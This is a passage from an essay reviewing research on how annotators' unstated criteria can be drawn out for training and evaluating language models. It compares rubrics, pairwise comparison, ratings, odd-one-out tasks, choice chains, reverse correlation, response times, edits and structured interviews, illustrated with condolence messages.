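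The effect is real, then, but depends heavily on timing. It may be weaker in annotation, because annotators can reread both messages while witnesses have to rely on memory. Evidence about thinking aloud is also mixed. Bloxham, Boyd and Orr cite an experiment in which thinking aloud made people worse at spotting deep analogies between stories and drew their attention to surface features. They also cite studies of school examiners in which it didn't significantly affect the grades given.

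A cautious protocol would record the annotator's choice before asking for her reasons. That way, stating her reasons can't affect the choice, but she has to reconstruct them afterwards.

### Nine experts and their own criteria

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tested whether such reconstructed criteria help a model judge as an expert does. Three language-technology researchers and six people from the IT industry first scored business proposals generated from patents. The six aspects they scored included technical validity, market size and innovativeness. They then completed a questionnaire about their professional background, how they scored each aspect, and why they would give particular scores to some example proposals.

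The researchers then tried to make LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, imitate each expert. They used model editing, which makes targeted changes to a trained model. Developers have mostly used it to correct facts. Every edit used a few proposals the expert had scored. One version added only her background, a second added her background and stated criteria, and a third also added her reasoning about examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

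| Expert | Accuracy with background only | Accuracy with criteria added | Accuracy with criteria and reasoning added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33.8% | 35.8% | 35.4% |
| B | 31.9% | 29.0% | 26.1% |
| C | 23.3% | 20.9% | 23.3% |
| D | 20.3% | 20.3% | 15.6% |
| E | 22.8% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| F | 28.2% | 27.4% | 25.0% |
| G | 31.7% | 18.3% | 21.7% |
| H | 34.4% | 31.1% | 26.7% |
| I | 38.6% | 34.3% | 25.7% |

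Adding the stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. Average accuracy fell from 29.4% to 26.3%, and to 24.3% when the researchers also added the reasoning. Most of the changes are small, and each expert had only about 49 test proposals on average. If the criteria made no difference, a split at least as uneven as seven to one would occur about 7% of the time.

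Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on tacit knowledge, which their criteria left out. They also note that they collected the criteria after the scoring, so the experts may have been rationalising. The experts' standards may have changed too. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had shifted by one point. This inconsistency makes the model's accuracy look less poor.

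The model or the editing method could also explain the result. Lin and colleagues tested one small model and one editing method, which was designed for short facts and may work poorly with a page of advice about judging proposals. They could check this by giving the model each expert's scores with a different expert's criteria. If the wrong criteria did as much harm as the right ones, the method would probably be at fault. If the wrong criteria did more harm, the experts' descriptions would contain some information about their judgements.

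Xie and colleagues, by contrast, improved a language model's verdicts with a rubric they had tested and revised against recorded choices. Nobody checked whether the experts' criteria matched their scores before using the criteria. People vary so much in how accurately they report their own criteria that this check seems worth the small effort.

Across the editing experiments, the model matched about 36% of the experts' scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. A reader can judge much of a proposal's technical validity from the text, but has to know what already exists to judge whether it is innovative. Lin and colleagues don't report whether stated criteria helped more with some aspects than others.

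### Features, rules and the wording of the question

Even a clear criterion can produce different labels depending on how the question uses it. In *Judging Facts, Judging Norms* (2023), Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues showed people photographs of dogs, among other material. Some participants said whether a dog had certain features, such as looking aggressive. Others read a housing rule against aggressive dogs and said whether the dog broke it. The researchers counted a violation whenever someone in the first group had reported a forbidden feature. This produced more violations than the direct judgements did, by about 20 percentage points for the dogs and 8 for photographs of clothing that might break a dress code. Models trained on the descriptions also predicted more violations than models trained on the direct judgements.

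With a rubric, annotators usually record which features a message has, and a formula turns their answers into a verdict. An annotator who reads "he is in a better place" in a note to a bereaved colleague will agree that it assumes a religious belief, so the note loses a point. If someone asked her whether the note was presumptuous, she might say no, because the sender and the colleague go to the same church. The formula could therefore penalise messages that she would excuse.

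Wording matters even when no rule is involved. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the software that would learn from them. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose it collects a coin while driving the wrong way in one clip, and heads straight for the destination without arriving in another. The first clip contains more points, but the second shows better driving. Most reward learning assumes people compare the points within each clip, while an alternative assumes they compare the quality of the decisions.

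Some participants had to say which path they preferred, others which had "better immediate outcomes", and others which reflected "better decision-making". The last two questions each moved choices in the intended direction, but the effects were small, and only the one for immediate outcomes was statistically significant. Only nine participants answered each question. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, a question aimed at one way of judging moved people significantly towards another.

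Teaching people to calculate the points or the quality of the decisions worked much better, at least in the same game. But following the instructions didn't always make the data more useful. People taught to compare points within the clips made choices that more closely matched the assumption that people choose this way, yet the software learned worse rewards from their choices than from those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to how hard it is to work out the true rewards from such comparisons.

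The researchers aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. They could tell the two apart because they had taught everyone the value of a coin and a destination. Nobody has set values like these for condolence messages, so if a supervisor trains annotators to reward brevity and they begin choosing shorter messages, he can't tell whether he has helped them express their judgement or replaced it with his own.

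### Where written criteria help

Sadler exempts some work from his criticism. If students have to design a method for solving a class of problems, a marker can check whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how well it handles difficult cases. If nothing else matters, those criteria fully define quality. Much of what developers ask of models is similar, which may explain why rubrics have been useful for medicine and science. A reply either warns of a dangerous drug interaction or doesn't, and a tired annotator is more likely to notice a missing warning if her checklist includes it.

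Written criteria also help when someone can test them against known answers, which is possible for chick sexing but not for a rubric for condolences. The instruction sheet for sexing chicks helped novices because the people who wrote it had found the feature that mattered and knew the sex of every bird in the photographs.

Written criteria help least when quality depends on how the parts fit together and the judges' own impressions are the only standard. Even then, a few criteria may work as minimum requirements. For example, the supervisor could reject any condolence that gets the dead man's name wrong or asks for a favour, however sympathetic it is, and let the annotators choose freely among the rest.

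## Which tasks draw out criteria without asking for words?

An annotator who can't explain her choices can still make more of them. She can also score messages one at a time, sort them into piles, pick the odd one out of three, adjust a message towards what she wants or rewrite it. None of these tasks requires her to name a criterion, but they differ in what they reveal about her criteria, how much work they take and how they go wrong.

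### Teachers without mark schemes

Some assessment researchers want schools to replace marks with comparative judgement, in which a teacher reads two pupils' essays and says which is better. Several teachers judge many pairs, and software turns their choices into a score for each essay, usually with the Bradley-Terry model. Advocates argue that teachers can recognise good work that no rubric fully describes, and Sadler argues much the same about holistic grades.

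Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, explain how researchers usually measure the reliability of such scores:

reliability = (variance of the scores − average squared error) / variance of the scores

If the scores of a hundred condolence messages have a variance of 4 and an average squared error of 0.8, the reliability is 0.8, which means that about 80% of the variation reflects real differences between the messages, as the judges see them, and the rest is noise. A more direct check is to split the judges into two random groups, score the messages separately from each group's choices, and correlate the two sets of scores. This gives lower figures because each group supplies only half the data.

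*Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites a review of 16 comparative judgement exercises in which reliability ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Markers with rubrics are usually less reliable than that on essays. Comparative judgement benefits from having several people see each essay. One judge's harshness also doesn't matter, because it lowers both essays in a pair equally.

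This reliability takes time to achieve. After analysing 101 datasets, Kinnear and colleagues conclude that ten comparisons per item are generally enough, and advise researchers to aim for a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. A hundred messages would need 1,000 comparisons, with each message appearing in about 20 of them. In one study that Kelly and colleagues describe, judges took 33 seconds to compare two reports of an experiment and 51 seconds to mark one. At ten comparisons per report, comparing would take more than six times as long as having one person mark each report once. The difference is smaller when marking is slow. For primary pupils' writing, the faster half of a group of judges averaged 3 minutes 15 seconds per comparison, while marking a script in detail would have taken an estimated 15 to 20 minutes. Ten comparisons per script would still take longer, at about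 32 minutes.

Kelly and colleagues think advocates of comparative judgement have claimed too much for it. Advocates often quote the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that all judgements are comparisons, but they rarely add that he called those judgements "little better than ordinal" and spent much of his book on how badly people judge. Louis Thurstone, who worked out the mathematics of comparative judgement in the 1920s, used handwriting samples and short statements, which people can take in almost at once. A teacher comparing two long essays may have half forgotten one by the time she finishes the other. She may then judge each against a standard in her head, which comparative judgement was supposed to avoid.

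The most important objection to comparison tasks is that judges can agree with each other about the wrong thing. When students and teachers separately compared accounts of a chemistry experiment, the students favoured factual recall and the teachers favoured scientific explanation. The reliability was 0.89 for the students and 0.87 for the teachers. Similarly, if recently bereaved people and people who have never lost anyone compared the same hundred condolences, both groups might produce very reliable scores but rank different messages first.

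Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, reply that they never assumed the method was valid and have spent years testing it. In one of their studies, postgraduates who had given up mathematics at 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, and the resulting scores agreed only modestly with those from mathematicians. So the method doesn't produce an impressive scale from just anyone's choices.

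Researchers can get from scores to criteria by recording the features of each piece of work and checking which ones go with high scores. When mathematicians compared definitions of proof, this method showed that they favoured definitions consistent with those that philosophers of mathematics give. Primary pupils' scores on mathematics tasks partly reflected how well the children could write, a criterion that a teacher might never state.

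### Does a rating agree with a comparison?

Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers chose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Annotators might similarly prefer one reply when comparing two, but rate the other higher when they see them separately.

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both 1-to-7 ratings and pairwise comparisons of the same language model replies. Over 500 pairs, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Most mismatches involved a tie. In 45% of pairs, one format produced a winner and the other a tie, which happens easily when two decent replies both get a 6. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs. The ratings and comparisons also seem to have come from different people, so some mismatches may be due to the annotators rather than the format.

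The feedback format also mattered when they tested trained models. They fitted one reward model to ratings and another to comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies. When people compared the picks with another model's replies, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on ratings raised it by 5.3. When people rated the replies instead, the gains were about 4 points for the model trained on comparisons and 5 for the one trained on ratings. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may overestimate how much the training helped.

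Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 graduate students rate and compare replies at different times, so that differences between people wouldn't be confused with differences between formats. The students judged 720 pairs from the data of Bai and colleagues, under instructions that deliberately didn't define quality. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with each other at 0.48 when rating and 0.43 when comparing, so comparisons were no more reliable.

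A student's ratings and her direct comparison of the same pair gave the same result 60% of the time and opposite winners 12% of the time. When two different students compared the same pair, they gave the same result 59% of the time. Changing the format therefore altered the answer about as often as changing the student did. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats measure related but different things. They may be right, but nobody repeated a task in the same format, so some of the changes could be ordinary inconsistency. Inconsistency less easily explains why the pairs that strongly divided students in one format were mostly different from those that divided them in the other.

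An annotator who sees only condolence message B ("Please accept my deepest condolences") might give it 5 out of 7, because it is polite and contains no mistake. Beside message A, which mentions tomatoes, it reads like a printed card. The comparison may bring out a criterion that the annotator would not have thought to apply to B alone. Ratings are still useful because they can show that both messages are dreadful, while a comparison only records which one is better.

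### Comparing piles

Comparisons take a lot of clicking. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lets people compare whole groups at once. The software sorts short videos of a simulated robot so that similar movements sit near each other on a circular chart. The user picks two groups, moves any video that doesn't belong, and says which group is better. If one group has six videos and the other four, the software records six pairs, enough to include every video at least once. Recording all 24 possible pairs often left the robot stuck with a poor way of moving.

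Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning tried comparing in groups and in pairs, for 21 minutes each. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups and made slightly fewer mistakes (10.8% against 12.8%), but found the groups more tiring. Robots trained on the group comparisons got 60.9% more reward on average, but with ten users this difference could be due to chance.

Kompatscher and colleagues also report a 69% gain in reward from simulated users, but those users chose which groups to compare by looking at the true rewards, which no real user could do. The ten real users didn't have to discover a criterion, because the instructions gave them the same written criteria that Christiano and colleagues had given their contractors. The experiment therefore shows that people can apply a known criterion faster with groups, but not that groups help reveal a criterion people can't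 state.

Sorting condolence messages into piles might still help an annotator notice her criteria. If she has put eight messages in the good pile but keeps wanting to take out the one that ends "let me know when you're free", she may begin to see what bothers her about it. Nobody has tested this with this interface, and its designers doubt that it could handle the huge variety of text a language model can write. Comparing whole piles also loses detail, because if she prefers one pile overall, the software may record its weakest message as better than the best message in the other.

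### Which of these three is the odd one out?

All these tasks ask which item is better. Annotators can also say which items are alike, without judging their quality. In "Revealing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Natural Objects Underlying Human Similarity Judgements" (2020), Martin Hebart and colleagues showed people photographs of three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. They collected about 1.46 million answers covering 1,854 objects, a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion possible triples.

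Their software gives each object a list of numbers, one per dimension, none of them negative and most close to zero. It measures the similarity of two objects by multiplying their numbers on each dimension and adding the results. It then adjusts the numbers until the two most similar objects in each triple tend to be the ones people left together.

Suppose the software finds two dimensions for condolences, which turn out to be how much the writer asks of the reader and how much the writer says about the dead man. Message A scores 0 and 2, and message B scores 2 and 0. A third message, "Tell me what I can do. He grew lovely tomatoes", scores 2 and 1.

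- A and B: 0 × 2 + 2 × 0 = 0
- A and the third message: 0 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 2
- B and the third message: 2 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 4

The model predicts that the annotator will group B with the third message and pick A as the odd one out. If she kept doing so, her judgements of similarity would depend less on the tomatoes than on whether the sender wants an answer.

Hebart and colleagues identified 49 dimensions. These predicted about 65% of new answers, compared with 33% for guessing and a limit of about 67% set by people's own inconsistency. Most of the dimensions were easy to interpret, such as being an animal, being food or being made of metal, although the participants never had to name any of them.

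People may notice a feature without caring about it, though. An annotator might separate long messages from short ones and have no preference between them. In "SIRL" (2023), Andreea Bobu and colleagues therefore collected similarity judgements as a first step towards learning preferences. People watched three movements of a robot arm and said which two were most alike. From their answers, the robot learned to represent similar movements close together, so the representation reflected the differences people noticed, such as how near the arm came to an object. The robot then used this representation to learn what a particular person wanted. In simulations and a user study, this worked better than using representations learned without similarity judgements.

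The same two steps would suit the annotator who says "warmth" but always picks messages that contain no request. Odd-one-out questions could reveal that she distinguishes messages that contain requests from those that don't, and her comparisons could then show how much that counts. This would supply a list of attributes to weigh, like the one Morris and colleagues' participants got from a table. Fifty messages make 19,600 triples, and although a sample would be enough, the method would still be slow because reading three messages takes much longer than glancing at three photographs. It would be impractical for long research reports.

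### A chain of choices

In all these methods, the annotator judges items that somebody else has chosen. If none of the condolences is any good, she can only say which is least bad. In "Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People" (2007), Adam Sanborn and Tom Griffiths let each choice determine what the person sees next. For the condolences, it would work like this:

1. Start with any message, such as B.
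2. Have software make a random change, perhaps removing the offer of help.
3. Show the annotator the old and new versions, and ask which is the better condolence.
4. Keep her choice, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the starting message no longer matters, and the chain visits each message in proportion to how well it fits her idea of a good condolence.

An example with two messages shows why. Suppose A fits her idea three times as well as B, and her choices follow this ratio, so she picks A 75% of the time. (This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score gap of about 1.1.) Imagine many such chains, with 75% currently at A and 25% at B. In the next round, a quarter of those at A move to B, which is 0.75 × 0.25, or about 19% of all chains. Three quarters of those at B move to A, which is 0.25 × 0.75, also about 19%. The movements cancel out, so the proportions stay at 75%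 and 25%. The same balance holds between every pair of messages in a larger set, provided the software is equally likely to propose B to a chain at A and A to a chain at B.

Sanborn and Griffiths used stick-figure animals whose legs, necks and other parts could vary in length and angle. People repeatedly chose which of two figures looked more like, say, a giraffe, and their sequences of choices settled on recognisable giraffes. They didn't have to say how long a giraffe's neck is compared with its legs.

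The method works less well if the annotator is very decisive. If she always picks the slightly better message, the chain will move to her favourite and stay there, so the researchers will learn her ideal but not the range of messages she would accept. If she is nearly indifferent, the chain wanders among all the messages. Each choice also provides little information, so a chain may need hundreds of rounds.

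Peter Harrison and colleagues sped this up in "Gibbs Sampling with People" (2020) by replacing the choice between two items with a slider. Each person moves a slider that changes one feature and stops where the item best fits the description. The next person starts from there with a slider for a different feature. The researchers used this method for colours, tones of voice and faces. A participant might adjust one aspect of a computer-generated face until it looked as trustworthy as possible, without knowing in advance what the slider would change. Averaging several people's settings at each step gave cleaner results, although it would hide any disagreement among them.

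Sentences have no ready-made sliders for an annotator to adjust, so Dun-Ming Huang and colleagues (2024) used a different method to study conversational tone. One person named the tone of a sentence, another wrote a new sentence in that tone, and the chain continued. In a separate chain, GPT-4 did both jobs. For condolences, a language model could write ten versions of a message, from formal to casual, and the annotator could move a slider to the best one. The next slider might vary length. But a chain can only explore changes that the software can make. If no slider controls whether the message asks for a reply, hundreds of rounds won't reveal that this is what matters to the annotator.

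### Finding an S that isn't there

Reverse correlation also starts from random variation, but the items don't depend on earlier answers. In "Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations" (2003), Frédéric Gosselin and Philippe Schyns showed people thousands of images of random black and white dots and asked which ones contained a letter S. They told participants that half did, though in fact none did. For each person, they averaged the images the person had picked and subtracted the average of the rest. The result looked like an S. Since the images were pure noise, the shape could only have come from the person's idea of the letter.

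The method can expose criteria that people would rather not have. In "Ethnic Out-Group Faces Are Biased in the Prejudiced Mind" (2008), Ron Dotsch and colleagues added random noise to a photograph of a face and asked Dutch participants which of two versions looked more Moroccan. They then averaged each participant's choices into a picture. Other people thought the pictures from more prejudiced participants looked more criminal. Asking those participants to describe a Moroccan face is unlikely to have revealed this.

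Sentences can't be averaged like dots, but an experimenter could have software build 100 condolence messages by including or omitting each of ten sentences at random. Suppose the annotator accepts 50 messages and rejects 50, and one of the ten sentences, an offer of help, appears in 15 of those she accepted and 35 of those she rejected. The offer seems to put her off. Because the software included it at random, this pattern can't be a side effect of length or religious language, as it could be with ordinary messages.

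But averaging, like a single fitted weight, can hide the fact that a sentence, such as the remark about the motorbike, helps some messages and ruins others. The experimenter could look at combinations of sentences, but would need far more judgements.

### What hesitation reveals

A click on message A looks the same in the data whether the annotator answered at once or agonised for a minute. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use the time as a measure of how strongly she prefers it. They rely on a standard model from psychology in which evidence builds up, with some random jitter, until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If g is the gap in value between the messages and a is the threshold, so that a cautious person has a high a, then:

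P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ag))

average decision time = (a / g) × tanh(ag)

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the gap grows. The time excludes the seconds she needs to take in the messages, which the model treats as fixed. With a set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give:

| Gap in value | Chance of picking the better message | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
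| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the gap grows from 2 to 4, her choices barely change, because she already picks the better message nearly every time, but her decision time halves. To make use of this, Li and colleagues count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, then divide the average choice by the average decision time. Under the model, the result is exactly g / a, so quick and consistent choices indicate a large gap.

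Recording how long a person takes to choose between two options helps most when the preference is strong. One study's formulas imply that, given plenty of data, if every pair of options had a gap in preference strength of 2, a choice with its response time would be worth at least as much as about seven choices without response times. At a gap of 0.5, the response time adds little. In simulations based on three real datasets, response times helped a system find a person's best option with fewer errors for the same total time from that person.

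When annotators compare condolence messages, a slow answer might mean that the two messages are close in value or on a par, but it might also mean that one was long or the annotator was distracted. Boerstler and colleagues found that people took longer over choices that went against their usual view, as the model would predict, but the patient descriptions in their study had a standard format and took about the same time to read. *ResponseRank* (2025) reviews evidence that people can infer how strongly others prefer something from how long they take to choose. It deals with distractions by ranking times only within groups of similar comparisons. The improvement it reports for language models came from using agreement between annotators, rather than response time, as the sign of a strong preference.

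A fast answer can also come from a bad habit. Someone who always picks the longer message can answer without thinking, and the model will overestimate the strength of her preference. Response times also don't indicate which feature she was responding to. Li and colleagues' method requires a list of features beforehand and uses the times only to help weight them.

### Letting people fix it

The annotator might express her standard best by doing the task herself. If she deletes only "Do let me know if there is anything I can do" from message B, her version differs from the original in one respect. Her choice between messages A and B is much harder to interpret, because they differ in length, formality and what they say about religion and tomatoes.

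"Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits" (Gao et al., 2024) describes a system that learns from users' corrections. The system drafts a summary or an email, the user edits it, and a language model guesses in a few words what the user wanted, such as a short and informal style. For a new task, the system looks up its guesses for similar documents and follows them. It succeeds if the user has to change less. The system beat several alternatives, but the users were simulated by GPT-4, which followed a written preference for each type of document. The test therefore couldn't show whether edits reveal criteria that nobody has put into words.

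For "Can AI Writing Be Salvaged?" (2024), Tuhin Chakrabarty, Philippe Laban and Chien-Sheng Wu hired 18 professional writers to edit more than a thousand paragraphs written by language models. The writers corrected seven kinds of fault, including clichés, needless explanation and a lack of specific detail. In "AI-Slop to AI-Polish?" (2025), the researchers trained reward models on the edits, treating each edited paragraph as better than the original. They then used a reward model to choose among a language model's revisions, and experienced writers preferred the chosen versions about two thirds of the time. The writers who made the edits could name many of the faults, so this doesn't isolate tacit judgement, but it does show that edits by skilled people can teach a model a standard that other skilled people recognise.

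Annotators can show their criteria through finished examples of their own, without a draft to work from. In "Show, Don't Tell" (2024), Omar Shaikh and colleagues asked people for fewer than ten examples of their own writing, such as emails. The researchers then trained a language model to prefer each example to the model's own attempts at the same task, which yields many comparisons from a few examples. This worked better than including the examples in the model's instructions.

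Editing takes minutes rather than the seconds needed for choosing, and it demands more of the annotator. Many people who can recognise a kind condolence would struggle to write one. An editor also tends to accept whatever is tolerable in the draft. If she leaves in a line about heaven that she would never have written, because the rest is fine, her edit will count as approval of that line. A deletion can also have more than one explanation. She may have removed "He is in a better place" because it presumes a belief, or because everyone says it.

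### Matching the task to the criterion

Any of these tasks will usually reveal an unstated criterion, but asking the annotator about it takes less effort. Finding an unrecognised criterion requires a task that makes it visible in the data and someone who can interpret the pattern. No task will turn an uncodifiable judgement into rules. A protocol can at best supply examples that a person or a model might learn from, and those examples need to preserve the circumstances that decided each case.

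| Task | Unstated criterion | Unrecognised criterion | Uncodifiable judgement | Tried on language model outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two items | Yes | Yes, if the features vary separately | Supplies examples | Yes |
| Rating one item | Yes | Yes, but ties hide small differences | Supplies examples | Yes |
| Comparing piles | Probably | Untested | Poor, because it blurs single cases | No, only robot movements |
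| Picking the odd one out | Yes | Yes, if it affects what seems alike | Shows what people notice, not how they decide | No, only photographs and, in a similar task, robot movements |
| Chains of choices or sliders | Yes, if the software can vary it | Yes, with the same limit | Supplies typical examples | Barely, in one study of conversational tone |
| Reverse correlation | Yes | Yes, if it counts the same way in most cases | No, because averaging removes the circumstances | No, only images |
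| Response times | Strength only | Strength only | Strength only | No clear test |
| Edits and demonstrations | Yes | Yes, if the person can fix what she dislikes | Supplies examples in their context | Yes |

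## Can dialogue and repeated grading help people find words for their criteria?

The annotator says she chooses for "warmth" but always picks messages that contain no requests. A better question than "Why did you pick A?" might help her name her criterion. Psychologists and engineers have been designing such questions since the 1950s. More recently, researchers have asked people to grade a language model's outputs until they notice what they object to, or have used a model to suggest wording for their criteria.

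### Questions for experts who can't explain themselves

In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which reasoned from if-then rules drawn mostly from interviews with specialists. The interviews were slow because many specialists could do their work far better than they could describe it. Some engineers turned to the repertory grid, the interview method that Bloxham and colleagues later used with university assessors. The psychologist George Kelly published it in 1955 as a way to learn how people see others in their lives, by asking them to compare three at a time. In the 1980s, John Boose at Boeing wrote a program that asked experts to compare the options they chose between, also three at a time.

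Suppose the supervisor shows the annotator messages A and B and a third message, C: "I'm coming round on Sunday with soup, and you needn't talk." He asks which two are alike, and how. She says that A and C "let you off". When he asks what B does instead, she says that it "gives you a job". He asks for other ways that two of them are alike. She says that B and C could be for anyone, while A could only be about this man. She adds that B and C offer help, while A doesn't. She then rates each message from 1 to 5, both on each contrast and overall.

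| Contrast, from 1 to 5 | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives you a job – lets you off | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Could be for anyone – only about him | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Offers no help – offers help | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bad condolence – good condolence | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The supervisor adds up the differences between each row and the last one to see which contrast best matches the annotator's overall verdict. For "lets you off" the differences are 1, 0 and 1, a total of 2. The other contrasts total 4 and 5, so "lets you off" is the closest match. Three messages are far too few to trust this ranking, and a real grid might use ten. But the annotator has now found her own words for something she had only been calling warmth.

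The question is easier to answer than "why?" because she only has to describe a difference between the examples in front of her. She doesn't have to know whether it affects her choices, so the supervisor has to check that separately, as he would with odd-one-out questions. A grid also reveals only differences that the examples contain. If none of the messages mentions the motorbike, she won't say that some details about the dead man are painful.

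Gary Klein and colleagues developed another interview, the critical decision method, for people such as fire commanders. The interviewer asks the expert to tell the whole story of one difficult case, then goes back over it decision by decision, asking what she noticed, what she expected to happen, what would have changed her mind and what a beginner might have missed. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) used it with the neonatal nurses in Kahneman and Klein's example. The detailed questions brought out more cues than the nurses had mentioned when describing a case without interruption.

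The senior nurse who told her student only to look at the patient could probably answer questions like these. She might remember, if asked what she noticed about the old man, that he kept glancing at the telephone. If asked what would have changed her answer, she might say, "If he'd wanted to ring someone." But she would be describing the case from memory, knowing how it turned out. An annotator who has judged 200 pairs of messages may not remember any of them well enough for such an interview, though she may well remember a condolence that once hurt her.

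### Criteria that change during grading

Both interviews work best with someone who has plenty of experience with the cases, but developers often ask people to write criteria for outputs they haven't seen yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes how nine people who build software with language models tried this. The researchers' tool, EvalGen, suggested criteria, which the participants could change. It then wrote several automatic checks for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to a language model. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen kept the checks that best matched their marks. In the task the researchers provided, a model had to pick out the names of people, organisations and other entities from 100 tweets.

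Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also had to grade some to find out what their criteria were. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Sometimes people added a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes they reinterpreted an existing criterion. Two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often outputs failed this test, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

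One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, even though she didn't think it was bad. Such an annotator would do well on a test of self-agreement, but her marks would no longer show what she thought. The two participants who graded some outputs before choosing criteria were glad they had, and one of them found rules that weren't in the instructions to the model. Another participant, who had started with the criteria, said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first.

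Putting a criterion into words didn't always settle what it meant. All the participants wanted outputs without hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the model shouldn't list Nike at all. Another wanted the model to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both of them the same check, which looked for the symbol, so it suited only the second. More grading wouldn't have helped the first participant, because every check that EvalGen had written for that criterion was based on the same misreading.

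The study is small, and the participants were judging a fairly mechanical task. If their criteria for listing names changed after a few dozen examples, criteria for condolences probably would too. Someone writing a rubric for condolences in advance would be unlikely to think of a rule against mentioning the motorbike the person died on.

### Did the examples reveal the criteria or supply them?

A person who adds a criterion after reading an output may have held it all along and needed a reminder, or may have picked it up from the output. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, studied this by collecting criteria before and after people saw outputs. The participants were five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had been clients or students of such professionals. Each read three requests to a chatbot, such as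 a request for advice about Crohn's disease or a hint with an algebra problem. They spent about ten minutes writing criteria for answering each request, then about fifteen minutes reading three models' answers and revising or adding criteria. Five language models did the same task.

Some of the later criteria look like existing knowledge that an output brought to mind. A dietitian who saw an answer recommending potentially harmful diets added that answers shouldn't include the paleo diet or carb cycling. She presumably hadn't learned this from the answer, which said the opposite. Other criteria described what an output had already done. One answer began by saying that a cereal was a poor choice for the user, and a dietitian then wrote that answers should say straight away whether a product is ideal. The average number of criteria about visual layout rose from 0 beforehand to 1.4 afterwards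 for the dietitians, and from 0 to 1.8 for the teachers.

Experts, clients and models also wrote more similar criteria after reading the answers, because they all drew on features in those answers. Szymanski and colleagues ask how much of this change is real drift and how much is overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does badly on new ones. They recommend asking experts for criteria before showing them any output.

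That would protect the criteria experts can already state, but it would lose those they can state only after seeing a mistake, which matter most for tacit judgement. The study can't separate the two explanations because everyone working on a request saw the same three answers. If researchers randomly gave people different answers to the same request, a criterion that came up regardless of which answers people read would be unlikely to be copied from them. Researchers could also check whether the later criteria predicted people's verdicts on new answers better than the earlier ones did. Szymanski and colleagues didn't test whether any of the criteria made scoring more reliable.

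### Labels, rules and prompts

If people find it so hard to settle on words, it might be better to let them label examples and leave the words out. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, compared the two approaches with 37 people who couldn't program. The participants imagined that their own videos about gun control had attracted a flood of comments. First, each of them marked 100 real YouTube comments as "keep" or "remove", and the researchers set these marks aside as a test. Participants then built a filter in three ways, in random order, with 15 minutes for each:

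- by labelling more comments, from which a simple statistical model learned
- by writing rules that combined keywords, with suggestions for similar words
- by describing unwanted comments in ordinary English for GPT-4, with examples if they liked

The filters were about equally accurate, with average differences of less than half a percentage point, but they made different mistakes. Recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter removes, averaged 21 percentage points higher with prompts than with labels and 23 points higher than with rules. Precision, the share of removed comments that were unwanted, was about 10 points higher with rules than with labels, while prompts didn't differ significantly from either. On F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, prompts scored 0.14 higher than labels and 0.11 higher than rules.

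Participants marked an average of 35 of their 100 test comments for removal, so a 21-point gain in recall means the prompts caught about seven more unwanted comments. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, the prompts must also have removed roughly seven more comments that people wanted to keep. Whether that is an improvement depends on which bothers a person more, seeing unwanted comments or losing wanted ones, and participants disagreed about this.

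Writing prompts was also quick, with people reaching 95% of their best F1 score within five minutes on average, though they made little progress after that. They read an average of 53 comments while writing prompts, compared with 133 while labelling. They struggled to explain to GPT-4 the difference between a threat and a comment that merely contained the word "shoot". Many gave up describing such distinctions and pasted in examples instead, and some wrote prompts that were essentially lists of forbidden words.

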